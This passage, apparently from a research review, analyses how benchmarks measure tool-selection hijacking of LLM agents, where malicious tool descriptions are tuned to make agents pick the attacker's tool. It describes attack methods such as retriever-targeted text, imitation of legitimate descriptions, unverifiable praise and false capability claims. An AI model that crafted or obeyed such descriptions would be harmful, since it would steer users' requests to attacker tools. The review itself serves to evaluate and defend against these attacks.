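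A malicious tool in a single user's library may have no competitor, since few people install, for example, two tools for resizing images. If it is the only tool able to do the job, it will get the request without any manipulation, and the attacker's problem is then to get it installed. Tests with several rivals are harder for the attacker than this case. TSABench, with one original and one imitation, lies in between.

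The hijacking experiments also differ in how well the competing tools match the request. In ToolHijacker's Father's Day task, the correct tools on MetaTool are GiftTool, ProductSearch, ProductComparison, Review and shimmer_daily. Their names suggest that they handle different parts of choosing a present and are not functionally equivalent. A malicious tool that claims to do the whole job has an advantage over tools that each do part of it, even if its description contains nothing designed to manipulate the model's choice. ToolTweak's groups of five similar APIs allow a fairer comparison.

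Counting the tools in a catalogue leaves out some of the ways an agent can complete a request. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can visit GitHub's website in a browser, run commands in a terminal, or use GitHub's MCP server. All three can complete many of the same requests. A malicious GitHub tool would have to compete with the agent's built-in abilities as well as with other tools, and none of the four collections represents those abilities.

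### The quality of the honest descriptions

If the legitimate tools have poor descriptions, any new tool with a well-written description will compare favorably. An experimenter could then attribute to the attack an effect that good writing alone would have produced.

There is some reason to worry that ToolBench doesn't closely resemble a real registry. ToolHijacker's lists of correct tools include entries such as "Recipe_v2 - go", "Email validator_v5 - Email" and "SMS Receive - /GetNumbers", and at least two names are in Spanish or French. Shi and colleagues removed entries with empty descriptions, but the remaining descriptions may still be uninformative. A control without the persuasive wording would be most useful on ToolBench, but they ran it only on MetaTool.

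TSABench's descriptions are short but clear. For example, the description of a tool that adds links to a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) uses 16 words to state what the tool does and give one rule for using it. TSA's imitation has 28 words, and AMA's version has about 60, including examples of suitable uses. None of Dai and colleagues' main comparisons includes an honest description of that length, so they can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra detail.

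One result from the same study comes close to such a control. In the simplest version of TSA, a language model rephrased the legitimate description regardless of which tool the stand-in agent had chosen. This version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, compared with 88.65% for the full method. An agent with no preference between an original and a copy would choose the copy half the time, so rewording alone gave the copy no advantage. This is decent evidence that TSABench's honest descriptions are not so weak that any rewrite beats them. But the rephrasing used only one query and one fixed set of tools, and a thoughtful human editor might do better.

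The model's accuracy without an attack suggests the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B picked the only suitable tool for 81.7% of TSABench queries, but picked TSA's malicious tool for 88.65% of the test queries when it was available. The malicious description apparently led the model to pick that tool for some requests that it would not have sent to the original. The comparison is only suggestive, because Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on the tuning queries as well as the test queries.

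It is still uncertain whether a malicious tool would face easier or harder competition in real registries than in TSABench. Microsoft's survey did not measure the wording or length of tool descriptions, but it found that the typical MCP tool has a parameter schema that names its inputs and annotates them, for instance with a type or a short explanation. ToolHijacker's prompt leaves out the schema, which might have helped the model recognise the better tool.

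Microsoft also mentions that Anthropic used an agent to rewrite the descriptions of defective MCP servers, which improved task completion time by 40%. Some published descriptions are therefore poor enough that an honest rewrite makes a practical difference. A malicious tool might do better against these than against TSABench's tools, but there is no figure for how common such descriptions are.

### What happens after a tool runs

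The Microsoft survey also tested the tools, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan calls for each server, and 1,312 different tools returned a result. Half of these tools averaged 98 tokens or fewer per response, but the mean was 4,431. The largest average was 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. Sixteen tools exceeded the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o could handle.

A hijacking experiment that ends with the first selection doesn't include these responses. In a longer job, the agent may choose its third or fourth tool with thousands of tokens of earlier output in its context. This could dilute the influence of a few persuasive words in a description, or make the model compare tools less carefully. The benchmark figures don't show which effect is more likely.

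Tool calls also fail often. Among 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 (59%) as describing an error. That share is probably higher than a normal user would see, since many popular services require a login that the automated test didn't have. When a legitimate tool fails, an agent may well try the next one, which gives the malicious tool another chance. Experiments that record only the first choice miss those later successes, so in this respect they underestimate the ASR for an agent that keeps trying.

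### Tasks and requests

Benchmark designers usually chose the tools first and then created requests to fit them. For ToolBench, Qin and colleagues sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT their documentation and three expert-written examples, and asked for instructions that would use those APIs. For requests involving several tools, they drew two to five from the same category so that the combination would make sense. This produced nearly 200,000 pairs of instructions and relevant APIs.

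Writing requests from tool documentation ensures that tools exist for each request, but the requests also tend to reuse the documentation's vocabulary. A retriever that compares the two texts can then match them more easily than it could match requests from people who have never read the documentation. TSABench has the same problem, since GPT-4o wrote its queries from each tool's metadata. An imitation of that metadata will also contain words that appear in the queries.

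Shi and colleagues used their own requests instead of ToolBench's ready-made instructions, but these are no closer to ordinary speech. Their medical task is to "enhance medical and health services", which reads more like a business goal than a user's request. The sample query asks for ten different things, including genetic ancestry, kidney function, cancer images, vaccination guidelines and nearby pharmacies. The eight tools on the correct list include three reports from the genetics company 23andMe and several sources of COVID-19 statistics. Judging by their names, none of the eight covers kidney function or cancer images.

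GPT-4o's near-perfect accuracy on ToolBench may therefore include many choices that met only a small part of the request. Because requests this broad favour a malicious tool with a broad description, ToolHijacker's ASR on ToolBench probably overestimates its ASR on focused requests, even though the large library lowers the ToolBench figure. The MetaTool queries are more natural. For example, one asks for high-resolution pictures of Saturn's rings for a presentation.

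A real attacker would also choose the task, looking for valuable requests with weak competition, so some selection by the experimenters is fair. But results on selected tasks don't give an average over everything that users ask for. Many requests name a product, such as Spotify or GitHub, and a model has a good reason to pick the tool with that name. Dai and colleagues removed queries that told the model to use a specific tool, because these bypass the selection they wanted to study. That makes sense for their question, but their ASR applies only to requests that leave the choice open.

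Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to make machine-written requests more realistic in *MCP-Bench*, which tests ordinary tool use with 250 tools from 28 live MCP servers. They criticise earlier benchmarks for spelling out the steps, which leaves the agent little to work out. A language model, o4-mini, wrote tasks that required several tools in sequence, then rewrote each one as a looser request without tool names or instructions. People inspected the results. Each of the final 104 tasks also comes with ten unrelated servers, which add more than 100 tools to the agent's choices.

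In one of these requests, an imaginary researcher is "a bit stuck" on why some melanoma patients stop responding to treatment. The researcher asks for influential papers, current clinical trials, side effects and several other findings, and the agent has to work out which of about twenty useful tools to call for each. This is a much harder test of tool selection than a hundred versions of "What is the weather today?" However, the request was written by a language model, and it is long and well organised. It doesn't represent users who type a few words and expect the agent to remember the rest from an earlier conversation.

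Human-written tasks provide the best available check, and so far the attacks still succeed on them. In Dai and colleagues' tests with several tools per request, TSA's ASR was 80.1% on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks were written by people, and 82.5% on MetaTool, whose queries were machine-written. ToolHijacker's ASR was 73.7% on MCP-Atlas and 69.2% on MetaTool. If these attacks depended on the regular phrasing of machine-written queries, they should have done much worse on MCP-Atlas. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the two benchmarks also have different tools. The MCP-Atlas tasks were also written for a benchmark, which encourages complete and solvable requests. None of the four collections records what people asked a working agent to do.

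## How do the number and kind of competing tools change the result?

The model chooses from the short list of tools in its prompt, however large the full collection is. Studies usually report the length of this list, but the attack success rate (ASR) may depend more on how many of the listed tools could do the task. For a weather forecast request, a malicious tool faces more competition from five tools that all give forecasts than from ten tools of which only one does.

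### ToolHijacker's sweep of k

Shi and colleagues varied k, the number of retrieved tools, from 1 to 10 on the space-picture task, using GPT-4o. At k = 1, the attack hit rate (AHR) and the ASR were both 89%. Above k = 3, the AHR stayed at 100%, while the ASR settled at 99% for the gradient-free attack and at around 96% for the gradient-based one.

When k = 1, the retriever returns only its top-ranked tool, and the model has to name that tool because it sees no other. The 89% figure therefore measures how often the malicious tool ranked first, not how well it persuades the model.

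Each MetaTool target task has only four or five correct tools, which limits how much competition a larger k can add. The malicious tool takes up one place, so a list of five has room for at most four correct tools, while a list of ten can hold all of them plus four or five irrelevant ones. Raising k from 1 to 5 therefore adds real competitors if the retriever ranks them highly, but raising it from 6 to 10 mostly adds irrelevant tools. The flat ASR at the upper end of the sweep is evidence that irrelevant tools didn't weaken the attack on GPT-4o, but not that the attack would succeed as often against nine suitable tools.

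The effect of competition is also hard to see when the ASR is 99%. Competition did lower the ASR of the weaker text, which was tuned with only two shadow tools. Shi and colleagues attribute that drop to the extra correct tools that reached the prompt as k rose.

### Adding tools that can't do the task

The tests of TSA, the attack that imitates one legitimate tool, do much better at separating the total number of tools from the number that can do the task. In each trial, Dai and colleagues give the model the legitimate tool, the malicious imitation, and fillers drawn at random from the other tools. Their formula counts the malicious tool towards the total, so a set of ten has eight fillers. On TSABench, each task has only one suitable tool, so the fillers can't do it.

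The attacker tunes the description with the same arrangement. TSA starts from ten candidate descriptions, and a small language model rewrites them according to which tool the stand-in agent picked. This model is given the earlier successes and failures, and it makes large changes until a candidate succeeds and small ones after that. Each time a candidate succeeds, the procedure switches to another query and draws new fillers, so that the text doesn't depend on one particular list. It then returns the successful candidate that reads most naturally, measured by how predictable the wording is to GPT-2, an older language model. Because the legitimate tool is present in every round, TSA's text is tuned to beat that tool's specific description.

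The table gives the ASR for lists of different lengths. The model is Llama 3.3 70B, which also served as the stand-in during tuning.

| Tools in the prompt | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA's ASR on TSABench | 90.07% | 88.65% | 79.94% | 80.14% |
| TSA's ASR on MetaTool | 90.07% | 87.94% | 85.10% | 80.14% |

Making the tool list four times as long lowered the ASR by about ten points on both benchmarks. Nearly all of the drop on TSABench came between 10 and 15 tools, while the drop on MetaTool was more gradual. The shape of the curve therefore probably depends on which filler tools happened to be chosen.

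Dai and colleagues suggest that a shorter list contains less noise and makes it easier for the agent to settle on the malicious tool. This fits their results for ordinary tool selection without an attack, where Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81.7% with 10 tools to 76.17% with 20, a relative drop of about 7%. Over the same range, TSA's ASR on TSABench fell by about 10% in relative terms. Most of the drop in ASR therefore seems to come from the confusion that a long list causes for any tool, rather than from resistance to the attack. On four models that the attacker hadn't used for tuning, going from 10 to 20 tools lowered the average ASR only from 81.91% to 80.40%.

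### The neutral share

To judge an ASR, one needs to know how often the agent would have picked the malicious tool without any manipulation. A useful reference point is the neutral share, which is how often an agent would select a tool if it were indifferent among all equally suitable ones. With b suitable legitimate tools and m malicious ones, the malicious tools' combined neutral share is

$$\text{neutral share} = \frac{m}{m+b}$$

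TSA's main test includes one attacker's tool and one competing tool that can do the task, so a competent agent with no preference between them would choose the attacker's tool 50% of the time. Filler tools don't change this share, because such an agent would never choose them.

Two of the older attacks in the same ten-tool test did only about as well as an honest duplicate of the legitimate tool would. One copies the legitimate tool's description and wraps it in a tag that marks it as important. It succeeded 48.22% of the time on TSABench and 44.60% on MetaTool. The other uses the advertising rewrites from MPMA, and it succeeded 43.26% of the time on TSABench and 45.39% on MetaTool.

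An even split between the legitimate tool and its copy would give each less than 50%, because the model sometimes picks neither. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy without an attack was 81.70% on TSABench and 91.27% on MetaTool, so an even split would give each tool about 41% and 46%, respectively. The older attacks' success rates ranged from one percentage point below these values to seven above. Most of that success came from the copy being on the list at all, with little due to its wording.

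### More suitable tools, and more malicious ones

Users may install several tools with overlapping functions, so Dai and colleagues also ran TSA against two and three suitable legitimate tools. In a separate test, they ran two or three malicious tools against one legitimate tool. An attacker could realistically do this because a client that installs an MCP server gets all of that server's tools at once.

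As the number of suitable legitimate tools rose from one to two to three, the ASR fell from 88.65% to 79.14% to 75.88%. The malicious tool's neutral share, which it would get if every tool were equally likely to be chosen, fell faster, from 50% to 33% to 25%. The attack's gain over neutral therefore grew from 39 to 46 to 51 percentage points.

A simple model of choice reconciles the two trends. Suppose the agent selects each suitable tool in proportion to a preference weight. Give every legitimate tool a weight of 1 and each malicious tool a weight of w. Then

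$$\text{ASR} = \frac{m\,w}{m\,w + b} \qquad\text{and, for one malicious tool,}\qquad w = \frac{b \cdot \text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}$$

With one legitimate tool, w = 0.8865 / 0.1135, or about 7.8. The agent behaves as if the malicious tool were almost eight times as attractive as the original. Dai and colleagues do not calculate such weights. The last three columns of the table are additional arithmetic on their ASR figures. The predictions apply the first row's weight of 7.8 to the other rows.

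| Legitimate tools | Malicious tools | Measured ASR | Neutral share | Weight implied by the ASR | ASR predicted from a weight of 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.65% | 50% | 7.8 | (used for the fit) |
| 2 | 1 | 79.14% | 33% | 7.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.88% | 25% | 9.4 | 72% |
| 1 | 2 | 92.13% | 67% | 5.9 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 95.03% | 75% | 6.4 | 96% |

The predictions are within four points of the measurements. This suggests that the malicious tool's description is roughly as persuasive against three legitimate tools as against one, and that the attack success rate falls only because the agent has more alternatives. Adding a second and third malicious tool raises the rate only slightly because the agent already selects the first one for most queries.

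The calculation assumes that the agent chose a legitimate tool every time the attack failed, and ignores trials in which it chose a filler or nothing. If such trials made up 5 of the 11.35 percentage points of failure in the first row, the weight would be 88.65 / 6.35, or about 14, rather than 7.8. They are probably common, since Llama 3.3 70B often missed the correct tool even without an attack, so 7.8 is best read as a minimum.

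It also assumes that the legitimate tools are equally attractive. TSABench is designed to have one suitable tool per task, and the description of the test omits the source of the second and third. If those two suited the request less well than the original, the model would choose them over the malicious tool less often, which could be why the implied weight rises to 9.4.

The formula also assumes that adding a tool doesn't change the preference between any two others, which may be false for near-copies. Three similar malicious descriptions will tend to attract the same queries, so the second and third add less than the formula predicts. The lower weights in the last two rows are consistent with this. A single weight also averages over all tasks, so it can't show whether a description is moderately persuasive on every task or always works on most tasks and never on the rest.

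Shi and colleagues also tried two malicious tools, using the weaker text they had tuned with a two-tool shadow setup. When each description promoted its own tool, the ASR at k = 5 rose by 24% for both versions of the attack. When both descriptions promoted the same tool, the ASR stayed near 100% as k increased. A second malicious tool can therefore make up for poor tuning, but can add only a few points to the ASR of a text that is already strong.

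### The same persuasiveness, different percentages

Preference weights help compare studies that use different numbers of competitors. A malicious tool with a weight of 7.8 would reach an ASR of 66% against four equally suitable tools, as in ToolTweak, but 44% against ten. The text would be equally persuasive in both tests, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that one attack was more persuasive than the other.

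ToolTweak's best result was a selection rate of 81.6% on DeepSeek against four similar APIs. By the same formula, that is a weight of about 18, more than twice TSA's, although the percentage is lower. On Llama 3.1 8B, ToolTweak's 34.0% is a weight of only about 2. The attacks ran on different models, and picking the best of ten rounds inflates ToolTweak's figures, so the weights don't establish which method is stronger. Still, by this formula, an ASR of 80% with five interchangeable tools is a stronger result than 80% with one original and one copy.

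Having many competing tools in the registry hinders the attacker mainly at the retrieval step. Once the malicious tool is one of five in the prompt, it has at most four competitors, and even a weight of 7.8 would get it about two-thirds of the requests.

### Agents are not indifferent to begin with

The neutral share describes an agent without preferences, but real agents have strong preferences before any attack. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured these preferences in seven models. They grouped APIs from RapidAPI into ten clusters of five, each for one kind of task, such as weather forecasting or translation, and wrote 100 queries per cluster that any of the five could answer. They ran each query five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once, and repeated the whole experiment three times.

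Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split. For K tools with selection shares P_i, it is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Blankenstein and colleagues measured how unevenly choices were distributed, once across the five tools and once across the five positions in the list. Their measure is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool or position for the shares to become equal. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one of five tools gets every request.

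| Model | Bias by tool | Bias by position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |

If Claude's bias of 0.370 came from a single favourite in each cluster, that tool would get 57% of the requests and the other four about 11% each. An experimenter who happened to choose the favourite as the attacker's tool would record an ASR of 57% without any attack, while choosing another tool would give about 11%. ToolTweak's averaged baseline of about 20% hides such differences.

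The models' preferences varied a lot between clusters of tools. Every model concentrated on one geocoding API, while choices among language-identification APIs were more even. Where no tool stood out, the models tended to rely more on a tool's position. Most of the newer models also favoured the same tools, with GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA as the exceptions. A malicious description that works on several models may therefore succeed partly because those models already share a preference.

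Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for the causes. Among seven tool features, the best predictor of a high selection rate was how closely the description matched the query in meaning, but a linear model with all seven explained less than 40% of the variation. When they replaced the description of each cluster's most popular tool with random text, about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to different tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. Scrambling names had a smaller and less regular effect. A malicious tool's ASR must therefore depend heavily on how well the competing tools' descriptions are written.

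A model's familiarity with a tool also affects how often it selects that tool. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million further tokens filled with the metadata of a single language-identification API, and its selection rate for that API rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This is still below the neutral share of 20%, so exposure in training explains only part of a preference. But a well-known tool can have an advantage over a new one for reasons that don't appear in its description.

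### Position in the list

The cleanest way to test the effect of position is to offer a model two identical tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, that each came with only the tool needed. They added a second tool with the same description and parameters. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. GPT-4.1's figures add up to more than its overall success rate of 81.0% because it sometimes called both tools and each call counted.

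Some of this effect may come from the tools' names. The setup adds 1 to one tool's name and 2 to the other's, and Qwen 2.5 7B also favoured the tool numbered 1 in the ToolTweak experiments. In their main experiments, Faghih and colleagues ran every test case in both orders so that position would not favour either the original or the edited description.

The direction of position bias depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran exploratory trials in which models chose between two tools with neutral descriptions. GPT-4o always chose the first tool, DeepSeek-V3 and three other OpenAI models chose it in 80 to 97% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 21%. Listing an attacker's tool first would thus make most of these models more likely to choose it, but Claude less likely.

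ToolHijacker's malicious tool probably had a favourable position in the prompt. The retriever ranked it first for 89% of the space-picture queries, so if the prompt lists tools in the retriever's order, it was the first tool listed in most trials with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues' gradient-based attack had an ASR of 100% with three of the four retrievers but 95% with OpenAI's, which they think is because OpenAI's retriever ranked the malicious tool lower.

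However, position can't explain most of the 99%. The control version without the persuasive wording should have ranked about as high, yet its ASR was only 5%, far below the 20% or more expected from an agent choosing at random. GPT-4o was evidently biased toward the legitimate tools on this task, and the persuasive wording had to overcome that bias. This kind of control is more informative than a calculated neutral share because it includes the model's existing biases for or against the listed tools.

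### How far ordinary advertising goes

If a plain sentence of advertising has as much effect as an optimised attack, a high ASR is better evidence of how easily models are swayed than of the attack's strength. Using the same pairs of tools, Faghih and colleagues tested small edits to one description. When they added one sentence that called the tool the most effective one and urged its use, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B the ratio was 7.8 to 1.

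With one original and one copy, such a ratio is close to a preference weight, and these two ratios are about the same as TSA's minimum weight of 7.8. The experiments use different models and counting methods, and TSA's text also has to look innocent to a human reader. Still, nobody had to tune the added sentence against a stand-in model.

Other edits had weaker or less consistent effects. Claiming that the developers actively maintain the tool gave ratios of 4.3 to 1 on GPT-4.1 and 1.8 to 1 on Qwen. Mentioning a famous company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9 to 44% but hardly affected Qwen. Combining several edits produced ratios above 11 to 1 on both models, and the study bases its claim of over ten times more usage on this result. Across a wider group of ten models, though, the combined edit reached only about 3 to 1 against the original description (56.3% to 18.3%), while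 the best simple assertion reached about 11 to 1.

Wang ran a more tightly controlled experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. Each trial offered two tools with the same functional description, plus neutral sentences to even out the length. In some trials, one description also included praise that could not be checked, such as superlatives or claims of popularity. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one tool, and Wang ran each trial with the tools in both orders. The table shows how often the models chose the tool under test, without praise and with four kinds of praise combined.

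| Tool under test | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No praise, listed first | 76% | 86% |
| No praise, listed second | 29% | 8% |
| Praise, listed first | 94% | 98% |
| Praise, listed second | 98% | 82% |

Averaged over both positions, praise raised the share from 53% to 96% on nano and from 47% to 90% on mini. In a final test on task types Wang had held out, the gains fell to 35 and 31 points. Wang calls the results provisional because independent raters have yet to confirm that the praise contained no factual claims.

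These results also show a weakness in the preference-weight model, because the same text had very different weights at different positions in the list. Wang uses the same rule of proportional choice and estimates that praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 23 on nano and 10 on mini. But on nano the multiplier was about 5 for a tool in the first position and 130 for one in the second. TSA's weight of 7.8 can therefore describe the conditions of that test, but it isn't a fixed property of the tool's description.

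Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent relation to selection rates. They analysed 50 existing APIs that differed in many other ways, whereas Wang and Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording. The controlled comparisons are better evidence about what praise can do. The analysis of existing APIs suggests that praise didn't separate popular tools from unpopular ones, at least in this older collection.

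Wang also went beyond two tools in an exploratory test with five, one of which had a sales-heavy description. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose that tool in every trial, regardless of its position in the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 47% of trials, compared with a neutral share of 20%. The sales text in this test also included additional capability claims, so praise may not explain the whole effect.

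### Competitors that fit the request better

So far the legitimate and malicious tools have been able to do the same job. Wang also tested praise on tools that were worse for the task, and the outcome depended on what was wrong with them. Neither nano nor mini ever chose a praised tool that didn't cover the required region or language. For example, they never chose a tool that only forecast weather in the United States for requests about Nairobi, however much it was praised.

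When a tool's numerical limit on recipients, file size or search results was too low for the task, praise raised nano's selection of it from 16% to 51% of trials, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, file management, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. The other tool's limit was 2 GB, so the model had to compare megabytes with gigabytes.

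A clear difference in function can protect an agent from persuasive wording, but only when the descriptions are accurate. Wang's weaker tools state their limits, but an attacker can falsely claim worldwide coverage or a 10 GB limit because the model cannot check the claim before it calls the tool. In the hijacking experiments, the malicious tool always claims to do the task.

Each legitimate tool in ToolHijacker's Father's Day task does only part of the job, so the attack success rate probably reflects both the malicious tool's persuasive wording and its more suitable function. No preference weight can separate these two effects. Blankenstein and colleagues' clusters of similar APIs and Wang's pairs with identical functional text avoid most of this problem.

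### Competitors that advertise too

In almost all hijacking experiments, only the attacker has optimised their tool's description. Legitimate developers also earn money or attention when agents use their tools, and Wang argues that they have the same reason to add praise. If praise increases a tool's chance of selection, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by adding praise, whatever the others do, but once all have added it, their shares of selections are equal again and all have spent effort on the writing.

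A few head-to-head tests indicate how an attack might fare when competing tools also have edited descriptions. In tests by Faghih and colleagues across ten models, a tool whose description included the best simple assertion was used correctly in 81.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for a competitor with its original description. When the competitor's description combined several edits, the figures were 36.8% and 38.3%, so the assertion no longer gave an advantage.

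TSA kept more of its advantage. Dai and colleagues gave the agent six descriptions of the same tool: the original, TSA's version and the versions from four other attacks. The agent chose TSA's version in 50.4% of trials, three times the neutral share of 17%. With a weight of 7.8, TSA's version would have been chosen about 61% of the time against five copies of the original. Most of the fall from 88.65% therefore comes from the larger number of suitable tools, and a smaller part comes from four of the competitors also having crafted descriptions. The 50.4% is still far from the figures in the abstracts, and TSA had not been tuned against those competitors.

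A client could also enforce the neutral share by choosing at random among suitable tools. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, then picked one of them at random. The small model almost never included an unsuitable tool, and the method largely evened out GPT-4.1 mini's selection rates. An attacker with one tool against one legitimate tool would then get about half the requests, however persuasive the tool's description was. But the small model left out some suitable tools, about 23% of them when only two were available, and the remaining tool then received every request. Blankenstein and colleagues did not test the small model with malicious descriptions, which might persuade it to leave out competing tools. Random choice would also favor attackers who publish several tools, since three malicious tools against one legitimate tool have a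 neutral share of 75%.

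## What do hit rate and attack success rate count?

The same trials can give quite different percentages, depending on which outcome the experimenter counts as a success and which trials go into the denominator. Hit rate and attack success rate, the two rates in common use, also cover only the early steps of an attack, not whether the selected tool then runs or harms anyone.

### Presence among the retrieved tools

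The attack hit rate (AHR) counts the malicious tool as retrieved wherever it ranks among the k retrieved tools. It cannot fall as k grows, and it reaches 100% by definition once k equals the size of the library. An AHR is therefore informative only if relevant tools have to compete for the k places.

Shi and colleagues have the retriever return five tools (k = 5), and each MetaTool task has only four or five correct tools, so the malicious tool has to outrank at most one of them. An honest new tool with an accurate description would probably manage this too, so the AHR of 100% on MetaTool is weak evidence that the attack improves on an honest description. The ToolBench tasks have at least eight correct tools for the same five places, so the AHRs there, 95.14% for the gradient-free attack and 97.29% for the gradient-based one, are stronger evidence.

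Rank matters because models often favour tools near one end of the list. Mean reciprocal rank, a measure used in search engineering, scores first place as 1, second as 1/2 and fifth as 1/5, then averages over all queries. The AHR gives first and fifth place the same credit.

Shi and colleagues report the hit rate (HR) for correct tools only when the library contains no malicious tool. Measuring it again during the attack would show whether the malicious tool had pushed legitimate tools out of the prompt. One malicious tool can displace only one other tool, but five could take every tool slot in the prompt, leaving the model no legitimate tool to choose.

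### Splitting the success rate into two steps

As long as the model can select only retrieved tools, and both rates cover the same queries, the attack success rate (ASR) is a product:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{AHR} \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Retrieval happens before the model receives any input, so the AHR is the same for every model that uses the same retriever. We can therefore calculate the second factor, the model's own part in the result, for all eight of ToolHijacker's target models. The last column below divides each ToolBench ASR for the gradient-free attack by the AHR of 95.14%. On MetaTool the AHR was 100%, so the second factor equals the ASR.

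| Model | MetaTool ASR | ToolBench ASR | ToolBench, selected once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.00% | 93.29% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.14% | 77.88% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.14% | 77.57% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.71% | 89.00% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.43% | 79.57% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.43% | 92.00% | 96.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.00% | 78.57% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.43% | 85.14% | 89.5% |

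For Llama 2 7B and the two Claude models, retrieval accounts for the whole drop between the benchmarks. Once the malicious tool was in the prompt, these models picked it at least as often on ToolBench as on MetaTool. The other five picked it 6 to 17 points less often, so something about the ToolBench tasks or competing tools also made the malicious tool's text less effective on those models. An agent that shows the model every installed tool would skip the retrieval step, so the last column is a better guide for such an agent than the ASR. However, the queries on which retrieval failed may also have been harder for the attacker at the selection step.

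Shi and colleagues also tested each part of the malicious description alone on the space-picture task with GPT-4o. In their notation, R is the part written for the retriever and S is the part meant to influence the model. The last column is again the ratio of the two rates.

| Version of the attack | Text used | AHR | ASR | Selected once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free | R and S | 100% | 99% | 99% |
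| Gradient-free | R only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradient-free | S only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Gradient-based | R and S | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gradient-based | R only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-based | S only | 99% | 16% | 16% |

In the gradient-free attack, R gets the tool into the prompt for every query but almost never gets it chosen. S gets it into the prompt for only 65 of the 100 queries, and GPT-4o then chooses it for 63 of those. The retriever therefore caused 35 of S's 37 failures. The end-to-end figure of 63% alone could suggest that GPT-4o rejected the tool about a third of the time. However, the 65 queries are the ones closest in meaning to S, and GPT-4o might have rejected the tool more often on the other 35.

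In the gradient-based version, R and S depend on each other. S alone is retrieved for 99% of queries, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the optimisation filling it with information about the target task. But GPT-4o then chooses it only 16% of the time, compared with 95% when R is present. This is probably because the attacker tuned S token by token with R in front of it, so removing R changes the text that the optimisation had fitted. It therefore makes little sense to credit each part with a certain number of percentage points.

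### Comparisons with attacks that ignore the retriever

ToolHijacker's large lead over older attacks comes partly from including R. None of the five manual attacks it was compared with includes a functional description, and the best of them reached an ASR of 32.14% on MetaTool. Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to retrieval, but they report no AHR for any of these attacks.

Without the hit rate, the same ASR can support opposite conclusions about the model. The naive attack, a bare instruction to pick the attacker's tool, had an ASR of 4.14% on MetaTool. If the retriever returned that tool for 5% of queries, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 83% of those cases, but if it returned the tool for 80%, GPT-4o did so in only about 5%.

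The comparison with JudgeDeceiver is especially hard to interpret, because the gradient-based version of ToolHijacker uses JudgeDeceiver's optimisation algorithm. On MetaTool, JudgeDeceiver scored 26.71% and the gradient-based ToolHijacker scored 91.86%. But on the space-picture task, ToolHijacker's S without R scored only 16%, so much of the gap could come from adding R rather than from better optimisation.

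A fair comparison would put the same R in front of every attack's selection text, or place every malicious tool directly in the prompt, and report how often the model selects the malicious tool once it is in the prompt. The tests by Dai and colleagues come close to the second design because they have no retriever. On MetaTool with ten tools, ToolHijacker's ASR against Llama 3.3 70B was 82.97%, while a manual attack that copied the legitimate description into a tag marking it as important scored 44.60%. That lead of about 38 points is smaller than ToolHijacker's 64-point lead over the best manual attack in the original study. Retrieval alone may not explain the difference, since the two studies also used different models and manual attacks.

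### Which trials are in the denominator?

Suppose an agent receives 100 queries. It chooses the malicious tool for 60, the legitimate tool that the attacker imitates for 20, some other tool for 5, and no tool for 15. Three reasonable definitions of attack success rate (ASR) give three different results.

| Denominator | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Queries for which the agent called any tool | 60 / 85 | 71% |
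| Queries for which it chose the malicious tool or the imitated one | 60 / 80 | 75% |

Shi and colleagues use all queries as the denominator. This choice makes little difference in their setup because the prompt requires the agent to select exactly one tool. In the tests where they report both the share of malicious selections and the share of correct ones, the two add up to at least 99%. The total would probably be lower if the agent could answer without a tool.

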